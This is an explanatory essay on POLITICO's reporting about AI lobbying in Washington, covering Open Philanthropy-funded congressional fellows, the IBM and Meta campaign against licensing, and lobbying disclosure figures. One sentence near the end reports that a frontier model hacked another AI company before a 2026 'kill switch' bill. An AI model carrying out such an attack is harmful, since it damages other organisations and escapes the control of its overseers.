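# POLITICO's 2024 reporting on AI lobbying in Washington

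## POLITICO's 2023 reports on the AI safety network in Washington

POLITICO is an American news organisation that covers government and lobbying, and many of its readers work in or around Congress. From October 2023, its reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote a series of articles on the groups trying to shape US law on artificial intelligence. Most of the 2023 articles covered safety advocates, the groups and funders who want binding rules on the most advanced AI because they fear catastrophic harm. Bordelon reported in May 2024 that a campaign led by IBM and Meta was overtaking them (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

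Bordelon joined POLITICO in January 2022 to run its Morning Tech newsletter. According to *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor “Morning Tech” newsletter* (Ahmed, 2022), he had covered technology policy at National Journal for almost five years, and before that worked at Morning Consult and the conservative National Review. By late 2023 he was covering the tech industry's lobbying and influence in Washington.

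### Congress after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked for a federal agency to regulate AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, discussed his request alongside Congress's poor record on technical subjects. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, conceded that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". Members of Congress still introduced bills on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* lists one to create a national AI commission and two to give AI researchers shared infrastructure. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran his own inquiry, which began with listening sessions for tech executives.

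The most ambitious proposal was licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time. Altman favoured it. Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework that autumn. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

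Licensing posed a particular problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People in the lobbying debate usually call these models "open source". Meta released one, Llama 2, in July 2023. A developer cannot recall such a model once others have copies, and users can train its safeguards away, so a licensing office worried about misuse would have good reason to refuse permission. Defenders of open release argued that it lets start-ups and academics build on strong models without depending on a few large companies. Some of them suspected that OpenAI and its peers, which keep their weights private, wanted licences in order to shut out competitors.

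That suspicion is of regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues define in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions are necessary, so a licensing law that OpenAI lobbied for would not count as capture if it served the public.

The main public record of lobbying is the lobbying disclosure, a quarterly federal filing. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, an organisation must file if it discusses specific laws and regulations with decision makers or their staffs. The form lists the client, its lobbyists, the issues and the total spent. It does not divide the total by issue, so a company that lobbies on AI and on taxes reports a single sum. The form also misses some kinds of influence. A policy fellow on an outside salary would not normally appear in it, because the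 fellow works for a senator rather than lobbying the senator for a client.

### The October 2023 article

Bordelon's article of 13 October 2023, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", covered such fellows. The billionaires were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who backed Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI safety work in those years and a leading institution of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of the movement's funders prioritize AI risk.

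Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both of which were involved in AI rules. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, also highlighted the think tanks in Bordelon's account, including the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's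 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Two of the four senators were Republicans, but Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, later described the story in Semafor as being about fellows in Democratic Senate offices.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon gives recruits about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, and they then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, well below what AI companies paid. Zwetsloot had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months before helping to launch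 CSET, where he kept meeting technical people whom policy organisations thought too risky to hire. He did not yet have a legal entity, so Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a fellowship for such people.

According to Lazzaro, this is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. Many organisations place fellows in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon with many other organisations, including the Geological Society of America and a veterans' group. Horizon was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, when Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni.

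Lazzaro also wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly", but the public record contradicts this. Open Philanthropy's public grant page for the first cohort (2022) gives the cost, $2,869,940, and lists all fifteen fellows with their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits and five to government, including one to Heinrich's office. Horizon was also advertising its 2023 fellows on social media that August, two months before the article. Bordelon's contribution was to look at the placements together and ask what their combined significance was.

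It is harder to say how much Horizon depended on Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Zwetsloot said the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that the institute received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Of that, $11.8 million, or about 39 per cent, came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The next two funders on the list, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, largely pass on money for other donors, whom the filings do not identify.

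### What the critics charged and how the network replied

Critics told Bordelon that the network was steering lawmakers towards distant risks and away from harms that AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained of a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing worth caring about. He wanted to know the basis for claims of an AI takeover and how likely one was. In the critics' view, ordinary regulation suffered as a result, since rules against present harms would bind tech companies sooner than anything aimed at a future catastrophe.

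They also thought the network's agenda suited the leading AI firms, with which it had close ties. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. It was also linked to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, through investments, board seats and a marriage. In *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a piece for the right-wing magazine The New American, Miguel (2023) took the article as a sign that rich companies were paying to stoke fear of AI so they could get policies that would help their profits.

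Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued the reverse, saying that rules on frontier models would impose costs on companies that already had vast resources, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and would spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian replied that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI gives today's leading companies an advantage.

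Levine was thinking of small firms that stay below the threshold and never need a licence, while his critics were thinking of firms trying to catch up with OpenAI, which can bear the expense of a licence more easily than they can. The same law could spare the first group and put the second at a disadvantage. Which effect dominates depends on where the threshold sits and how much compliance costs, and in October 2023 no statute had fixed either.

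In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of them then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that industry would get weak rules or none, the opposite of the licensing story, and most did not think industry had captured US policy yet. Wei and colleagues also point out that companies with a stake in the outcome, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were among those accusing others of capture. The sample was small, and Wei held a fellowship at RAND, one of the think tanks in Bordelon's account.

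Levine told POLITICO that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up an organisation and pay the fellows directly, and that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot gave a similar account to The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month. He said Horizon took no policy positions and turned away donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, while fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. One fellow had helped run the health department's free COVID test programme. Zwetsloot also said he had found some people who came from AI companies quite critical of their former employers.

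These replies address whether Open Philanthropy gave instructions, and nobody had shown that it did. They do less to answer a worry about which experts it chose to fund. A funder that pays for experts in AI and biosecurity, and files the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", has already influenced which subjects a Senate office has staff for. But neither Lazzaro nor the Daily Caller News Foundation, in retelling the article, pointed to a bill that a fellow had altered.

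### POLITICO's coverage of industry

In August 2023, POLITICO looked beyond the safety network and reported on tech companies' lobbying over privacy in the states. The New American's *Big Tech Lobbyists Scoring Big Wins in State Legislatures* retells the case of an Oregon bill that would have let citizens sue companies for violations. Representatives of TechNet and other trade groups came to oppose it, and the proposal failed.

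On 4 November Bordelon and Hailey Fuchs published "AI Policy Yields a Goldmine for Lobbyists". Fuchs returned to the subject on 16 November in *K Street is taking AI lobbying to the bank* (2023), an episode of the POLITICO Tech podcast about Washington lobbyists selling themselves to companies as AI experts. Cheng and Tanglis (2024) cite the "goldmine" report in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen. They found in disclosure filings that the number of lobbyists hired to lobby on AI more than doubled in 2023.

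Bordelon's 3 December article, about AI fellows funded by industry, was the closest parallel to the October article. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed a "rapid response cohort" of six fellows in the Senate, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* presented the story to South Korean readers as one about companies trying to shape the rules in their own favour. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists the six as going to the Banking Committee and to five senators of both parties, including Heinrich and Rounds. Those two senators also hosted Horizon fellows, so each had one AI fellow whose post was supported by Open Philanthropy money and another supported by the tech industry.

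### Reactions among effective altruists

Several members of the effective altruism movement's online forum thought the October article was unfair, and some said that POLITICO had a history of covering them in bad faith. They complained more specifically that Bordelon held the critics to a lower standard than the defenders. After presenting Levine's argument about licensing, he wrote that many AI experts disputed it, but the forum members found no real argument in what followed. He also left Venkatasubramanian's questions about the basis for AI risk unanswered, although effective altruists had published a great deal on them.

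These criticisms have some force against the one article. But bad faith is a claim about motive, and it is hard to reconcile with the December report on AAAS, in which Bordelon raised the same suspicion about the same kind of arrangement, funded by Google and Microsoft. The amount of coverage was still lopsided. In the second half of December, he published three more articles on the safety network and related subjects. Two were about RAND, one covering its part in President Biden's executive order on AI and the other a warning from Congress to a federal science agency over a grant.

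Opinion on the forum was divided too. One member thought the questions about conflicts of interest were entirely reasonable, but guessed, with about 70 per cent confidence, that Horizon would look unremarkable next to the usual ways companies and foundations court Congress. Another, in the movement since 2011, had read through Bordelon's work and compiled a list of it in January 2024. This member concluded that Bordelon covered one set of interests after another and was no harsher on effective altruists than on the others, and expected him to move on soon to another Silicon Valley lobby. Bordelon's article on the IBM and Meta campaign appeared four months later.

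Tani reported in December 2025 that press stories, particularly POLITICO's, had bothered Open Philanthropy, and that in recent months it had brought in experienced political communications staff and renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Tani did not say outright that the stories caused the change of name. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gave other reasons: the organisation now worked with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, outsiders confused it with better-known bodies, and it had given up the radical transparency that "Open" once signalled. It did not list bad press as a reason, though few organisations would. The review that led to the new name began under the organisation's first director of communications, who arrived in the summer of 2024.

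## What POLITICO reported in May 2024

On 12 May 2024 Bordelon reported that safety advocates were losing ground in Congress to a newer set of lobbyists. He described "a loosely coordinated campaign led by tech giants IBM and Meta", which also took in the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI start-ups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. By his account, they were telling lawmakers that AI was less a threat to human existence than a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. (This account of the article rests on extracts that readers quoted in public discussion, not on its full text.)

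Bordelon claimed that a new coalition had formed, that its members were making the same case, and that key lawmakers had toned down their more worried statements because of it. Membership lists and public statements can largely show whether the coalition existed and what it argued, but it is much harder to establish whether it changed anyone's mind.

### The coalition and what its members stood to gain

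IBM had already joined the debate by May 2023, when Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, testified at the same hearing as Altman. She told senators that IBM was not a consumer-facing company and that it helped businesses use AI, for instance to run supply chains and detect fraud (*Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, 2023). A company like that gains if its customers can get good models without going through OpenAI or Microsoft.

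Meta gives its Llama models away. If free models are good enough, no rival can charge much for its own or control a technology that Meta's products need. A licensing office that could block releases could have ended that strategy. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in start-ups, which build on open-weight models and have few lawyers to handle a licence application. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains large models, so a rule that slowed training would probably reduce its sales. Koch has funded campaigns against regulation for decades, and his interest was probably more ideological than commercial.

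The clearest formal tie between IBM and Meta was the AI Alliance, which they launched on 5 December 2023. Its launch statement lists more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Intel, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face, NASA, the National Science Foundation, CERN and many universities. Most of its aims were technical, such as safety benchmarks, open models in many languages and software for AI chips. Its one political aim was to produce material to inform the public and policymakers about AI's risks and benefits and about IBM's "precision regulation". In an interview for *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023), Sriram Raghavan, a vice-president at IBM's research arm, said the members had tens of billions of dollars in research capacity between them and could "drive the narrative".

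Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, complained to Weiss that a very small number of institutions had dominated the past year's conversation about AI. Gil replied "You know who" when Weiss asked which ones.

But the Alliance was not the same as Bordelon's coalition. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia are not on the member list, and Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* counted Nvidia among the notable absentees. Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Cerebras did join, and the Alliance's plan to encourage a wider range of AI chips would, if anything, have hurt Nvidia. NASA and CERN, which were also members, seem unlikely to have lobbied against licensing. IBM and Andreessen Horowitz do have at least one link, since Bloomberg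 Government named both as clients of the same Washington lobbyist, Mehlman. Sharing a lobbyist makes it easy for two clients to coordinate but does not show that they did. Bordelon's description of the coalition as "loosely coordinated" seems about right, provided the emphasis is on "loosely".

Andreessen Horowitz was also willing to support political candidates, whereas IBM has a long-standing policy against political contributions of any kind, according to its policy pages. On 14 December 2023, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* (2023) that it would support candidates for the first time. He called the partners non-partisan, single-issue voters who would back anyone with an optimistic view of technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. Tech Policy Press questioned how new the pledge was, because the other co-founder,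 Marc Andreessen, had been donating to politicians for years. By July 2024, both founders were planning personal donations to support Donald Trump, Fortune (2024) reported.

Horowitz accused "Big Tech" of caring more about regulatory capture and its own monopolies than about progress. Most people would count Meta as part of Big Tech, so although he and Meta shared an opponent in 2024, they may have had little else in common.

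He also thought his side had arrived late. At the end of January 2024, he met lawmakers and White House officials, and told Axios (2024) "Shame on us" for staying out of the first round. Supporters of open models complained to Axios that closed-model companies had played an outsized part until then. That fits Bordelon's picture of a new wave, at least for the venture capitalists, though IBM had already been making its case for eight months.

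### The case they made

Montgomery explained precision regulation, IBM's alternative to licensing, by comparing AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for each product depend on how it is used and hardly at all on the wrench. Under this approach, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide on loans or jobs would face strict ones, including impact assessments and bias tests. In written answers the following month, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she added that federal law should preempt state laws on similar matters and be enforced by agencies rather than through private lawsuits.

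IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued against licensing in an essay addressed to Congress and the administration, saying it would raise costs, slow innovation, disadvantage small companies and open-source developers, and cement the market power of a few firms. He pointed to semiconductors, where the government has never licensed the invention of a new chip but does regulate when, where and how people use chips. He still wanted developers to be liable for harm they cause, and warned against repeating Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

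Rules on use work well for lending, because regulators can find a bank and fine it. They are much less effective against a criminal group that uses a model to attack a power grid. The attack is already illegal, and the group would ignore any requirement to file an impact assessment. Safety advocates want controls on development because the developer may be the last party a regulator can reach. Krishna's comparison with chips has the same problem, since officials can stop a shipment of chips but cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded.

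Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to write rules that suited them, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told O'Brien that raising fears about open source was a classic regulatory capture approach that Microsoft had used for decades to protect Windows and Office.

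IBM and Meta are unlikely advocates for small developers, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. Its weakness is that Krishna's essay never mentions a threshold. A licence required only for frontier models would spare most small companies, as Levine had argued on behalf of Open Philanthropy, though it would not spare Meta. The charge of capture can also apply to either side, since the definition that Wei and colleagues use covers companies that lobby to weaken rules as well as those that want strict ones.

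Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in the Alliance's launch statement that open development lets more people share the benefits, build products and work on safety. Krishna took a similar view of Biden's executive order in *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that open innovation was the best way to deal with safety concerns.

Opponents worried about what could happen after a model was released. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley told O'Brien that existing models could already help spread election disinformation, and drew a comparison with the atomic bomb. O'Brien also quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had imagined an AI system that learned to start its own biological laboratory. Sutskever admitted in the same interview that companies also had commercial reasons to keep models closed.

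Biden's order recognised that both sides had a point. It described substantial benefits to innovation from open weights and substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards, and gave the commerce secretary until July 2024 to recommend what to do. The benefit to innovation seems solid to the extent that people build on these models. The claim about scrutiny is weaker, because outsiders who have a model's weights may still know little about its training data. Lazzaro quotes researchers who called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". The danger depends on how capable the model is, because being unable to recall a weak model hardly matters.

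**China.** The argument is that a country that makes its developers wait for permission will fall behind one that does not. People were making it before the Alliance existed. In September 2023, Senator Young said the United States had to lead so that the technology would carry American values rather than those of the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Young Joins CNBC's Squawk Box to Discuss AI Insight Forum* (2023), a page from his office.

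The strength of the argument depends on how long a licence would take and how many models would need one, and in May 2024 there was no law from which to judge either. The argument is also awkward for the companies that were giving their models away. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including developers in China, so Meta was sharing part of the lead that the coalition wanted to protect. Meta's defenders can answer that if American companies stop releasing open models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. That reply is reasonable, but it is about whose models become the standard and does little to support the claim that safety rules would let China catch up.

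The coalition's remaining argument was that nobody had shown frontier models to be dangerous. In 2024, this was largely true of catastrophic harm. Safety advocates could answer that there is often no proof of a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens. But legislators have to specify what a law forbids, which is hard to do when the danger is poorly understood. One option is to require tests and incident reports first, which would be much less demanding than licensing and would give Congress evidence for later laws.

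### What the lawmakers had said before

Bordelon's evidence for a change of tone came from three members of Congress. Two of them led the House task force on AI.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the task force's co-chair, seemed to have changed his position the most. Bordelon recalled that in 2023 Lieu had said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and had called for regulation to prevent several scary scenarios. In 2024, Lieu told Bordelon that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said.

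The phrase comes from a January 2023 opinion piece, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023), and the original reads rather differently. Its first paragraph describes autonomous weapons roaming the streets, but ChatGPT wrote that paragraph after Lieu asked for something attention-grabbing. He said it reflected his views. The harms Lieu himself described were mostly present ones: a pile-up in a San Francisco tunnel after a Tesla's self-driving feature apparently malfunctioned, social media algorithms that helped to radicalise extremists, and facial recognition that is less accurate for people with darker skin. He was freaked out by AI left "unchecked and unregulated". He wanted a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, with a commission first to work out what it should regulate.

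Lieu's position did shift, but less than the contrast suggests. In early 2023 he was ready to give an agency broad powers over a technology he called poorly understood. A year later he wanted someone to name the harm first. But he had been naming specific harms all along, and few of them were related to frontier models.

The case of Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, is even weaker evidence. Bordelon wrote that after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced AI was so dangerous. Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" and said that AI's possible harms did not include an army of evil robots taking over the world.

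Obernolte had been using that line for at least a year, so although IBM may have found an ally in him, it did not make him a sceptic. A Washington Post profile from May 2023, reprinted in the Press Herald, opens with the line and adds that he had "said it many times". In the same profile he opposed handing AI over to a bureaucracy and said Congress could not write protections until it understood what it was protecting against. His own article that month, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (Obernolte, 2023), also mentions the robots and their red laser eyes. In Fox News' *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage*, he responded to an open letter, apparently the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, by asking, "What are we afraid of?" Lieu asked almost exactly the same question in 2024.

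The third was Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. He told Bordelon that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they were with the steps the government had already taken. His earlier comments were similar. In August 2023, according to Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023), he expected no sweeping AI law and thought many existing laws "merely need to be applied". The Washington Times (2023) reported the same view that October.

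By the start of May 2024, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had relayed news from POLITICO that Young and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced AI models. That plan is hard to reconcile with Young being content with the steps already taken. He may have changed his mind late, or the plan may have been less firm than it sounded. If he did drop a licensing bill that spring, he would be a better example for Bordelon than either of the congressmen.

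### Why the timing does not settle the cause

Bordelon wrote that the campaign had "caused" lawmakers to back off. His evidence was that lawmakers sounded calmer after lobbyists met with them, which several other things could also explain.

Lawmakers and lobbyists choose each other. IBM had good reason to seek out a committee chairman who already disliked licensing, and he had good reason to take the meeting. By May 2024, ChatGPT had also been in public use for eighteen months without a catastrophe, which would have calmed some people whether or not lobbyists had spoken to them. Biden had signed his executive order in October 2023, so Young had government steps to be comfortable with that did not exist when Lieu wrote his article. Obernolte, who said that his colleagues had become more realistic, opposed licensing himself and was describing his own side's progress.

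The lobbying may still have had an effect. Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them, and a sceptic with good arguments is more useful in a committee than one without. Wei and colleagues point out that political influence is hard to measure and that most information about it is not public. Better evidence of influence would be a bill that took its wording from a company's draft, or a comparison between members who met IBM and similar members who did not.

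Lieu and Obernolte's later actions suggest that they meant what they said about needing a specific harm. On 23 July 2026 each introduced a bill on frontier models. Lieu's would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the bill came days after a frontier model had hacked another AI company. In an article supporting the bill, Lieu named catastrophic cybersecurity incidents as the danger, the kind of specific harm he had asked for two years earlier. Obernolte's bill would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He said it would protect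 Americans from "catastrophic risk". Because the bill relies on disclosure and audits, it is consistent with his objection to licences.

### How effective altruists read the article

One member of the effective altruism movement's online forum recognized Bordelon as the article's author and complained that, although he obviously covered money in politics, he treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. The complaint fits the October 2023 article better than this one. Here Bordelon called the IBM and Meta campaign a "new influence web", which doesn't suggest he saw it as normal, and his December report had already questioned tech companies' money in the Senate.

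In a more useful comment, one member divided the debate into three camps. The firms that release open-weight models accused the closed-model firms of seeking regulatory capture. Advocates of a pause in AI development accused the closed-model firms of hypocrisy, and both the pause advocates and the closed-model firms accused the open-weight firms of making bioterrorism easier. On this view, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were in the middle, with pause advocates pushing them to slow down and open-weight firms pushing them to open up. Pause advocates had mostly sided with the closed-model firms, but that alliance looked shaky now that so many safety staff were leaving OpenAI. The member wondered whether a heavy tax on frontier development might suit both Meta and the pause advocates, but added that the analysis was quite likely wrong.

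The three-way split does help make sense of Bordelon's story. Altman and the safety advocates had both wanted licensing, though for different reasons, so its defeat was a loss for both. A lawmaker who turned against licences because they would favour OpenAI had not necessarily decided that AI was safe.

Other members blamed their own side. One was appalled that lobbying could shut down careful safety work, but thought the article made a fair point because safety advocates had not been clear about which risks they meant or how large they were. Another took Young's remark as a warning about appeals to the general public. This member guessed, without data, that people who know little about AI fear it, that people who learn a bit more relax, and that only some of those who go further come to accept the technical arguments for worry. If so, a campaign built on that initial fear would lose lawmakers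 as they learned more. The pattern would also explain how Young grew comfortable without IBM persuading him.

One member reasoned that opposition to strict rules would grow with the share of the world's private wealth that those rules would wipe out. If that share kept rising, regulation might become much harder to pass than it already was in 2024.

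## What lobbying records and legislation from 2024 show

The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI nearly tripled in 2023. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counts them by searching disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Henshall (2024) reported in TIME's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* that OpenSecrets had found 158 organisations in 2022 and 451 in 2023. Other reports give 458 or 460 for 2023, probably because some organisations filed late or amended their forms. Most of the increase came before IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* (2023) counted more than 350 organisations in the first nine months of 2023.

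Public Citizen's study found more clients, 566 in 2023, because it used wider search terms, including autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. Cheng and Tanglis's figure of 3,410 lobbyists for these clients counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so someone who lobbies for both Apple and Oracle counts twice. There were 2,136 individual lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups hired 85 per cent of the 3,410.

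Only a fifth of these lobbyists worked for tech companies. The rest worked for banks, carmakers, insurers, hospitals, universities and others, few of which would have needed a licence for a frontier model. General Motors, which hired 30, presumably cared more about self-driving cars. Neither IBM nor Meta was among the ten clients with the most lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce came first with 81, followed by the tax software company Intuit with 64 and Microsoft with 60.

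IBM and Meta may have had more influence than their own hiring suggests, because trade groups also lobby for their members. But those groups often have members on both sides. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a September 2024 Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, names Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM as members of the same group, the Software Alliance.

Advocacy was the second-largest category in Public Citizen's table, with 425 lobbyists, but not all of them worked for safety advocates or consumer groups. Some of the advocacy groups must have represented business, because advocacy and education clients together hired 581 lobbyists, while the non-corporate share of the total was only about 510.

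Public Citizen's later study, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), has the best count of people lobbying on AI issues in 2024. It found 3,101, up 40 per cent from 2,210 in 2023 and almost a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The study also searched for lobbying on data centres, so its figures can be compared with each other but not with those in the 2024 report.

### Misleading figures

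According to Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), OpenSecrets found that 648 companies lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. Tech Edition called this a 141 per cent increase, but 648 is 141 per cent of 458, so the increase was 41 per cent. In its opening line, Tech Edition also applied the 141 per cent figure to the companies' spending, which could lead readers to think that spending had more than doubled, although the figure is based on the number of organisations.

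The AP story, by contrast, understates the growth in organisations lobbying on AI, reporting 460 in 2023 and 462 in 2024. *AI Lobby Expands*, which also uses OpenSecrets data, gives more than 550 for the first half of 2024 alone. The AP probably compared an early count for 2024 with a full-year count for 2023.

### What the companies spent

Axios (2025) reviewed the main tech companies' lobbying disclosures for 2024. The totals in the table are from Axios, except for Anthropic's, which are from Tech Edition.

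| Company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million |
| Google | $12 million | $12.1 million |
| Microsoft | $9 million | $9.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 | $1.7 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.7 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |

Meta therefore spent about 14 times as much as OpenAI in 2024 and more than 30 times as much as Anthropic. In 2023, it spent about 240 times as much as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk. The fund spent $80,000 that year, according to a passage of TIME's article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali.

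These ratios overstate Meta's advantage on AI because the totals cover every issue. Meta was also fighting bills on privacy and children's online safety. If a tenth of its 2024 lobbying concerned AI, that would be $2.4 million, not far above what OpenAI spent. Nobody outside Meta knows the real share. The largest figure cited, the $957 million that groups lobbying on AI spent in 2023, also includes their lobbying on other issues. The American Medical Association alone spent $21.2 million that year, presumably very little of it on AI.

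The spending totals are uncertain. *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* (Minkin, 2025), an analysis for the campaign group Issue One, puts Microsoft's 2024 spending at $10.4 million, slightly less than the year before. Axios reported an increase. The two probably grouped filings differently.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told TIME that lobbying disclosures probably understate tech companies' efforts, because only talks about specific laws count. Small efforts are also exempt. As of 2026, an organisation need not register until it spends $16,000 a quarter on its own lobbying, or $3,500 on an outside firm, according to *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026).

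But the safety network also spent money that lobbying forms don't record. Open Philanthropy's grant for the first Horizon fellows was $2.9 million, more than OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2023 and 2024 combined. In March 2024 POLITICO reported that the Future of Life Institute had a $665 million "war chest" from cryptocurrency. Most of that was never going to be spent on Congress, but it shows that the $80,000 is a poor measure of the movement's resources. Some lobbyists also worked for both sides. A member of the effective altruism forum pointed out that in 2024 several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

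The lobbying records support two of Bordelon's points. Corporate lobbyists far outnumbered all others, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were both spending more on lobbying. The records can't show what any of the lobbyists asked for.

### What lobbyists told Congress

Henshall reported that many companies took a cooperative line on regulation in public but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. Because the meetings were private, the claim depends on what people who knew about them were willing to tell a reporter. Wei and colleagues make the same point in their study of regulatory capture, but they cite press articles rather than their own interviews, so their study doesn't independently confirm the claim.

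This is a problem for a simple reading of Bordelon's story, in which one group of companies wanted strict rules and another group blocked them. IBM and Meta had opposed licensing openly, so the companies whose private positions differed from their public ones would mostly be those that had welcomed regulation. If Henshall was right, safety advocates had weaker allies in industry than they appeared to have at the 2023 hearings, and licensing might have failed even without a campaign by IBM and Meta.

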